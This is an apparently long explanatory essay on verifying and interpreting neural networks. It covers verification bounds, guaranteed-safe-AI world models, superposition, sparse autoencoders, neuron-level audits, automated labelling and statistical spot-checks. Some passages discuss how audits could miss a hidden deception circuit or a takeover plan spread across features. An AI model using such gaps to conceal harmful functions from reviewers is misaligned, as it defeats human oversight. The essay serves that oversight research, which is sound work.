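The guarantee is weaker for layers after the first. The method replaces all the earlier layers with one linear approximation and must allow for its error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that gives a guaranteed bound on this error, but in practice they use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by 1.5 or 2. They describe all their results as sound, and an adversarial search found no counterexample in 450 trials. However, samples can miss the worst case, so the results for deeper layers are closer to careful testing than to proof.

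They demonstrated certification through successive layers only on a synthetic transformer with up to four layers. They also report results for GPT-2 itself that depend on the sampled estimate. The predicted next token stayed ahead of the other leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the full vocabulary for 20. In the next larger GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters, certifying attention in the second layer alone took about 45 minutes per input.

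### What a specification can express

Even with faster verifiers, it would still be hard to know which properties to check. "The label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 2 steps" is a complete specification, because the verifier can compute every term in it. But it is a weak one, because a network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it. This kind of robustness is useful only alongside evidence that the original labels are right.

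Nobody can yet write "does no harm" in this form. What researchers can do is verify a precise substitute. A set of questions called safeNLP, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, is a good example. Its designers were concerned about, among other things, chatbots that give harmful medical advice. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took sentences from a medical dataset, already sorted into two classes.
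2. They generated misspelled and reworded versions of each sentence in one class.
3. They used a language model to convert every version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence.
4. They asked verifiers to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, puts every point in the box in the right class.

A successful proof covers the classifier's behaviour on inputs inside the box. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, rewordings that fall outside the box, or what a chatbot says next. It also cannot show that people sorted the original sentences correctly. The designers suggest that such a classifier could screen the inputs to a larger system, which seems reasonable, but this falls far short of proving that the larger system gives safe advice.

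A more ambitious substitute would define a harmful output as any text that a trained classifier scores as harmful. This definition is precise enough that a verifier could in principle work with it. But a proof that a model never produces such text would also hold for a model whose harmful outputs the classifier fails to recognise. The uncertainty would move from the model to the specification, where it is easier to overlook.

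### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed specifying safety through an AI system's effects on the world. Their framework has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of a violation. The paper also ranks weaker and stronger versions of each component.

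Verifiers already handle small problems with this structure, though VNN-COMP does not call them by that name. In one set of problems, a neural network controls a simulated drone, and a second small network approximates the physics of flight. The specification requires the drone to return to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. The verifier checks the controller and the physics together as one network with 275 parameters. If the second network approximates a real drone's physics poorly, the drone may crash even though the proof is valid.

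*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to models of the world and do not give equally strong guarantees about the world itself. Critics think this gap rules out useful proofs about the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases. Those threats involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail, or measure well enough to give a model accurate starting conditions.

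Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. Engineers do not know the strength of every bolt in a bridge, so they allow generous margins, and a world model could likewise include margins for uncertainty. This works when the margins are small compared with the danger. When they are large, the model permits so many outcomes that the verifier cannot rule out the bad ones, even if none of them could really happen. Interval arithmetic had the same problem with h1 and h2. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which parts of the world people can model precisely enough.

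In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a publicly funded £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. Electricity grids are a plausible place to start, because engineers already write their limits as equations. One VNN-COMP benchmark set covers networks with up to 680,000 parameters that predict settings for a power system. The task is to check whether, as demand varies, the predictions could break the limits on power balance, line capacity, generator output or voltage by more than a set tolerance. For a general-purpose chatbot, the world model would have to cover what people do after reading its answers, which nobody has equations to describe.

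## Can a trained network be cut into parts that reviewers could divide among themselves?

Although anyone can cut a network's file into pieces, reviewers need pieces that each person can describe briefly without learning much about the others, like the modules in Parnas's second design. Researchers have tried using layers, attention heads, neurons, features and parts of the weights as these pieces.

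### Layers and attention heads

Layers have the clearest boundaries because the designers defined them. A reviewer would receive one layer's parameters and a record of its inputs and outputs on a sample of texts. But Kimi K3's 93 layers average about 30 billion parameters each, and a typical layer probably contributes to most of what the model does, so no short description of it would be true.

Attention heads are much smaller. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them, and a reviewer assigned to one head would receive its four tables of parameters. Some heads have a job simple enough to describe in a phrase, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token.

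Others seem to share a job. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) examines heads in the smallest GPT-2 that spread their attention widely and depend little on what the tokens are. A head turns its scores s into fractions with this formula:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The denominator of an attention head's softmax sums over every token the head can attend to, so normally no token's contribution can be worked out alone. In some heads, though, this sum often stays close to its average for a given kind of text, so a researcher can estimate it once from a sample and treat it as fixed. Each earlier token then makes a separate contribution, and the contributions of several heads add up to a rough summary of the surrounding text. Neurons in the first layer use this summary, and one of them distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. Reviewers who each examined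 one head could easily miss the combined summary.

### Neurons and superposition

A reviewer assigned one neuron would receive its input weights, its output weights and the texts that activate it most strongly. The neuron's output is fairly simple to describe, since it always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. It is harder to say what makes the neuron activate.

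A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2023 result from OpenAI researchers, who had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

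The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they could watch this happen. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how it works. Suppose the features are that a text mentions cats, rent or chess, and that activations can be negative. The network gives each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

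cats = (1, 0)

rent = (−0.5, 0.87)

chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect cats, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the cats direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A text that mentions only cats produces the activations (1, 0). The total for cats is 1, and the totals for rent and chess are both −0.5, so they become zero. Two neurons can therefore distinguish three features. But a reviewer who watches only the first neuron sees it go up for cats and down for both rent and chess, which looks arbitrary.

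This arrangement fails when features occur together. A text about cats and rent produces (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two totals is 0.5 when it should be 1. A text about all three subjects produces (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. If each subject appears independently in 1% of texts, these errors are rare, because only about 1% of the texts that mention any of the subjects mention more than one. If each appeared in half of all texts, half of all texts would mention at least two, and the extra feature would hardly be worth storing. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks stored extra features only when the features were rare enough.

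Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. A network with two neurons and two features might represent the features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), so that both neurons respond to both features. A researcher could rotate the axes to give each feature its own axis, but no rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions.

### Features from a second network

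If superposition is common, the parts to hand out are directions, and somebody has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for them in recorded activations. It takes a list of activations x and computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are parameters that training adjusts to make this quantity small:

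‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second penalizes feature activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_dec. Training therefore favors an accurate copy made from few active features. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest features.

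A transcoder does the same for a step of the computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output:

ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i, where f is again the list inside the ReLU. A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder gives researchers a readable substitute for a layer, so they can follow how earlier features produce later ones.

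Neither reward depends on which parts the original network uses. In the two-neuron example, suppose many texts mention both cats and rent because landlords often ban pets. To rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly, an autoencoder with separate features for cats and rent needs an activation of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single extra feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only 1. If there is room for another feature, training will therefore tend to add "cats and rent", even though the original network has no such unit. The penalty on activations also distorts how strongly features activate. With λ at 0.2, the best activation for a text about cats alone is 0.9 instead of 1, because raising it from 0.9 to 1 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

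Researchers also choose how many features to look for. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment on a model with 512 neurons, in which the number ranged from about 2,000 to about 100,000. A later Astral Codex Ten article, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text. An organisation dividing up the work would have a serious problem if two equally competent teams started from different lists of parts.

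The public website Neuronpedia shows the kind of material a reviewer would get. Its page for one feature of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has several automatic labels. One is "the impact, the most, the risks", and another describes the feature as a detector of common function words such as "the" and "is". The site also lists large public collections of such features, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope.

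Whatever the features miss is the reconstruction error, x − x̂. It has no label, and no reviewer is responsible for it unless someone keeps it as an extra part. Its size is also hard to judge. A researcher replying to Bushnaq in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* favours replacing x with x̂, measuring how much worse the model predicts text, and estimating how much less computing power in training would have made it equally bad. When OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the result was about as good as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same researcher warns that a common alternative, which compares the damage with that from deleting the activations, gives misleadingly flattering numbers.

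### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in January 2025, cuts up the weights themselves. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published that June, each table of weights W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (v_c) and writes to one direction in its output (u_c). For example, a table that doubles the first number in a list and triples the second is the sum of two pieces, one for each number.

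Many different sums give the same table, so training has to choose among them. For every input, a small extra network gives each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training rewards pieces that add up to the original weights, outputs that survive the random shrinking, and low importance for as many pieces as possible.

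A reviewer would receive one piece and the inputs on which it matters. Because the pieces have to add up to W, much less can be left out than with an autoencoder, and the method works on attention as well as MLP layers. The boundaries between pieces still depend on the training texts. If two pieces matter together on every text in the sample, the training does nothing to separate them, even if only one of them would matter on some text outside the sample.

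The first demonstrations used toy networks. In November 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs applied the method to the smallest GPT-2 and found pieces related to concepts such as golf and basketball. Ergo has almost 9,000 times as many parameters as that model. Finding some recognisable pieces is also much easier than accounting for the whole model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects to need several methods, with parameter decomposition for attention and something else for the residual stream. He considers MLP layers fairly tractable already.

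### Training a network to be easier to divide

All these methods start with a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models with most of the weights held at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, so a reviewer assigned to it would have few other parts to learn about.

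To measure the benefit, the team chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of each model as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining part was the circuit for that task. Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task, much like the one Somani later used for a proof, was to close a quotation with the matching mark. The sparse model does this in steps that a reviewer can follow on one page. One neuron activates for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

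The OpenAI team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to understand but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model, but had only preliminary results. Nobody is likely to use a hundred times as much computing power for a model the size of Ergo, so for now reviewers of large models have to work with ordinary ones.

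### Are neurons already the right parts?

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that ordinary training produces much better parts than most researchers had thought. The essay mattered partly because he had helped establish the opposite view, by co-writing the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and by starting the OpenAI project behind the 1.7% figure.

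*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) gives results for "neuron poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, including Qwen3-32B, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream. It passes the first through a smooth function similar to ReLU, which acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the second. If the sums are 2 and −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, so the neuron subtracts about 2.6 times its output weights from the stream. One neuron can therefore have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

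In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the unexplained share would be about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other cases came from poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated uses because the tool looked only at earlier text, whereas the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

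Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes experiments that looked for a shared theme, such as sleekness, and found that these neurons responded only to cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes lower its activation. Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

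The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and different tests. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose activations a short explanation could predict reasonably well, while the 2026 figure counts poles that somebody judged to have one main job. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The 70% and 1.7% figures cover the same model but still come from different tests.

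Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. He thinks the exact number matters little and the reason several things share a neuron matters more.

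Nanda's objection seems more important for dividing up a review, because a definition of "one job" is useful to reviewers to the extent that it lets them predict cases they have not seen. A history of how "iy" led to "do it yourself" may be true, but a reviewer with only the label "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". "V shapes" is a better label because it also covers pool tables, which nobody had in mind when they first described the neuron.

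### The technical paper and the first outside checks

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by its connections with other parts of the network, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This definition is more careful than "one main job", but "most" is a weaker claim than 90%, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

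They also tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the model used, and its prediction loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for tracing a particular output, but less so for finding rare harm, because 2.9% is an average that could reflect either a small rise everywhere or a large rise on a few unusual texts.

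An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated this test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may have more specialized neurons, as Cammarata believes, and still leave reviewers with many more of them to follow at once.

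The group also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is always on, untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all the active neurons together requires keeping only 12%. None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still preparing a study of that claim, and no independent replication had appeared.

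Other work from 2026 supports using neurons as the parts but does not settle how many of them have a single meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did, which removes one reason to train a second network. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, still described polysemanticity, where one neuron has several meanings, as widespread. It proposed using several AI agents to explain each neuron's separate meanings.

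Part of this disagreement arises because some people look at what activates a neuron and others look at what it outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the word "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It would seem polysemantic to someone sorting the texts that activate it, even though its output does the same thing in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so reviewers of different layers could largely share one vocabulary.

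In their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether such parts are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

All of these results depend on the texts that researchers happened to run. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this concern about both Goodfire publications and notes that the field began partly from a worry about behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary web text could have another that the sampled texts never activated.

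Even a complete and correct set of labels would not show how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it activates along with a representation of socks. The reviewers for pointed objects and for socks could each be right about their own part and see nothing wrong. Qwen3-32B's neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and dividing a review by neuron assigns none of those pairs to any reviewer.

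## How can millions of parts be assigned, labelled and spot-checked?

The amount of work depends first on the number of parts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 33,554,432 features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. At five minutes per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, reviewing every feature would take about 1,400 person-years, or seventy times the effort of the seL4 proof. That estimate excludes the roughly 6 × 10^14 pairs of features. Someone who looked at one pair a second, day and night, would need about 18 million years. These features also describe only one point in the model, halfway through its layers.

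Skipping the features that never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the total, would cut the work to about 490 person-years but might miss rare harms. Most of these features are probably failures of the autoencoder's training, since Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce their number. But a feature that activates once in 10 million tokens on average would be inactive throughout such a sample more than a third of the time, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell it from a training failure.

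### What each way of dividing the work leaves out

Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and looked for the features that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento. They found features for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals. An organisation could assign these features to reviewers by component, behaviour or path.

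If the work is divided by component, one reviewer gets the California feature, along with thousands of unrelated ones, and another gets the Lakers feature. The main advantage is that the list of features is finite, so a manager can see which ones nobody has reviewed. But nobody is assigned to check combinations of features, such as California with capitals, or the reconstruction error, which could be up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

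If the work is divided by behaviour, each reviewer is assigned one, such as "refuses to write scam emails", and looks for every part involved. Templeton and colleagues often searched this way. They ran a set of prompts on one topic, kept the features that activated on all of them, and discarded those that also activated on unrelated prompts. This division makes a reviewer responsible for the combinations of parts within each behaviour. However, somebody has to list the behaviours, and nobody reviews a behaviour missing from the list or a component that plays no part in any listed behaviour.

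When the work is divided by path, each reviewer gets one input and follows the computation from there to the output. This keeps the workload manageable, because on average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. At five minutes each, they would take at most 25 hours to review, and they form only about 45,000 pairs. Most of the active features hardly affect the answer, but a reviewer can't find the important ones by picking the most strongly active. In the Sacramento example, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most strongly active and the California feature the 97th. Ranking features by their estimated effect on the answer worked much better. But each reviewer learns about only one input, and nobody is responsible for the inputs that weren't chosen.

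A sensible organisation would probably list in its register, for each component, every reviewed behaviour and path in which that component took part. The register would then show which components had not appeared in any reviewed behaviour or path. A rare harmful function could most easily escape notice in those components, and a system with millions of parts would have a great many of them.

### Labels written by a language model

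No organisation is going to hire people for 1,400 person-years of labelling, so language models do most of it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the method in notes for a university class. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and save the excerpts that activate the part most strongly.
2. Show these excerpts and their activations to a language model (the explainer), which proposes a short description.
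3. Give the description and some other excerpts, without their activations, to another language model (the simulator), which predicts how strongly the part activates on each token.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations, usually with a correlation. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

Suppose a feature's activations on the five words "The cat chased a tiger" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. Given the description "animals of the cat family", a simulator might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8, which has a correlation of 0.79 with the actual activations. Given "pet cats", it might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97. The second description scores higher even though it omits tigers, because correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations. The lower-scoring description would be more useful to a reviewer who needed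 to know about tigers.

OpenAI's 2023 study *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the source of the 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL, made the method well known. Just over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI considered most of those neurons not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, although asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its description raised the scores.

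OpenAI also pointed out that a description of what activates a neuron leaves out what the neuron does next. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. And because the descriptions record a correlation, even one with a high score could fail on unusual text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly, checking whether each neuron activated on all the texts that mention the described concept and no others, and whether it had any causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence of a causal role.

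A description can fail this test because the part activates on texts unrelated to the label, or because it stays inactive on texts that match it. Templeton and colleagues measured the first kind of failure by asking another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. Nearly all the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature matched the label, while some weaker ones were on text about other monuments and tourist attractions. The second kind was harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept.

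*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That seems a good defence of the label as a summary, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know everything the feature contributes to, since many weak activations could add up.

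### More careful labels and their cost

One response is to let a part have several labels. NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues built in 2026, uses four AI agents to label a neuron. The first drafts broad explanations, the second splits them into single conditions, and the third groups similar conditions into separate meanings. The fourth rewrites the description of each meaning for up to five rounds, trying eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

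Liu and colleagues found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. The final descriptions had average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66, of which the rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10. Even these more careful labels therefore explain only about 15% to 44% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The test also covered only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each chosen layer, and someone worried about rare behaviour would pick different neurons.

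The number of meanings a neuron is given depends on how the system separates them. An older method described one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as activating on certain American cities, including Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Rolla. NeuronScope gave the neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. A person might say that the neuron has one meaning, university towns, and that none of the three descriptions quite captures it. This is the same disagreement as the one between Cammarata and Nanda, and it matters in practice here because a reviewer given the third description would expect the neuron to activate on Paris and Tokyo.

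This method takes a lot of computation. Five rounds of eight versions produce up to 40 candidate descriptions for each meaning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by 2026 standards, has about 460,000 neurons, so at five meanings per neuron the system would have to test up to about 90 million descriptions. Liu and colleagues accept that labelling every neuron in a very large model may take too much computation.

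Other tools don't need a list of parts. Researchers have trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language, such as what the other model is about to write. This suits a review by path, because each answer concerns one input at one moment. But the answers are harder to score than neuron labels. Anyone can use a neuron's label to predict its activations and compare the predictions with recorded ones, but there is no recorded right answer to "What is this model planning?" The tool might infer the topic from the activations and then guess what a model would typically plan. The tool is also a second large network that nobody can trace.

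### Good scores from an untrained network

It isn't obvious what a high score measures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with a control experiment. They took Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. The randomised models have learned nothing and produce gibberish. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and the random versions, and had a language model label 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

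The labels were scored by how well a language model could use them to tell correctly marked words in excerpts from wrongly marked ones, which takes less computation than predicting every activation. In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Common measures of how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also often similar for the two kinds of network.

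The researchers ran a second comparison to check that the scores could fall at all. They kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that each occurrence of the word "bridge" had a different embedding. The label scores dropped to roughly chance.

The difference between these two comparisons may arise because "bridge" has the same embedding every time, even in a network with random weights, and the random layers turn it into a fairly consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can pick out that pattern, and the label "the word 'bridge'" then predicts it very well. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks the spread increased in later layers,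 as one would expect if those features represented more abstract things. Heap and colleagues leave open why random networks produce such tidy features, but their toy examples suggest that random layers preserve, and may even strengthen, a pattern already present in language.

A high score shows that a description predicts when a part activates, but not that training produced the part or that the network uses it. Still, earlier researchers had found that the scores could separate trained from random single-layer models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They recommend running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model every time. An average score of 0.8 would mean much more if the random copy scored 0.5 than if it scored 0.78.

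### How much a spot-check can show

If language models write the labels, people can still check a sample. Suppose a reviewer picks 300 of the 34 million labels at random and finds no errors. If a fraction p of all the labels were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)^300

At p = 1%, this is about 5%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. That is a strong result for 25 hours of work, and it holds however many labels there are. But with 34 million labels, it is still compatible with about 340,000 wrong ones.

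Larger samples help in proportion to their size:

| Labels checked, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Wrong labels this still allows | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 340,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 34,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,400 | 1.25 person-years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 340 | 12.5 person-years |

The lower rows cannot be achieved yet, because they require a sample with no errors, and labels with correlations around 0.5 would fall far short of that. If the reviewer found three errors in 300, the upper limit would rise to about 2.6%, or almost 900,000 labels.

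The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who misses half of them can claim only that the error rate is below 2%. A reviewer who sees the same strong examples the explainer saw will probably accept a wrong label for the same reason the explainer chose it, so it is better to show a random selection of activations, including weak ones.

Giving two reviewers the same sample also makes it possible to estimate how many wrong labels both missed. If one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one did. If the two miss errors independently, the second reviewer found about half of all the errors, so the total is about 30. Together they found 25, so they probably missed about five. Two copies of the same language model would tend to miss the same errors, which would make the estimate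 too low.

An organisation can also sample some groups more heavily than others. If 10,000 features matter most, a sample of 300 from that group with no errors implies at most about 100 errors among the 10,000. Choosing the group is difficult. If the organisation picks every feature whose label mentions weapons or deception, it will miss a weapons feature mislabelled "chemistry homework", which is the error it most needs to find. It can avoid this problem by choosing features on a basis other than the label's content, such as how rarely they activate or how poorly their labels scored.

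Random checks are good for estimating an average but bad for finding one particular item. If a single feature out of 34 million has a dangerous function that its label omits, a random sample of 300 features has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of including it.

### Ruling out a behaviour by listing every feature

In 2022 Anthropic researchers hoped that listing all of a model's features would let them make claims about every feature, and so show that certain kinds of circuit did not exist. They thought this might also address dangers nobody had anticipated, because the list would cover everything the network does. Both uses depend on labelling every part correctly.

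Checking that a model lacks a "deception" feature would be no use, because a model that can follow the plot of a novel has to represent deception somehow. Templeton and colleagues later found features for secrecy, biding one's time and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already on sale, and warned readers not to infer much from the features' existence. A useful claim about deception therefore has to be about connections, such as that no feature for deception takes part in the circuits that produce answers to users. Establishing this would require a complete list of features, correct labels and a check of how the features work together.

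The list of features for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. Templeton and colleagues thought a full list would probably be orders of magnitude longer, even for the one layer they studied. They also thought that finding all the features in every layer by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model. They didn't know how they would recognise a complete list. A list a hundred times as long would take 140,000 person-years to review by hand.

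Neurons have an advantage over features from a second network because nobody has to discover them and the list is complete from the start. Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so at five minutes per pole, covering them all would take about 130 person-years. That is a large project but not an absurd one, though it would leave out the attention heads.

Labelling is a harder problem. A 1% error rate would be excellent for labels that researchers use to find their way around a model, but a single unrecognised deception feature could make a claim that the model has none false.

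It is also unclear whether a correct list could exist. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that every variable in a good description of a model has a single meaning, partly because nobody has said precisely what a single meaning is. If some of what a network represents doesn't divide into units with one meaning each, reviewers could label every unit as well as possible and still have an inaccurate description.

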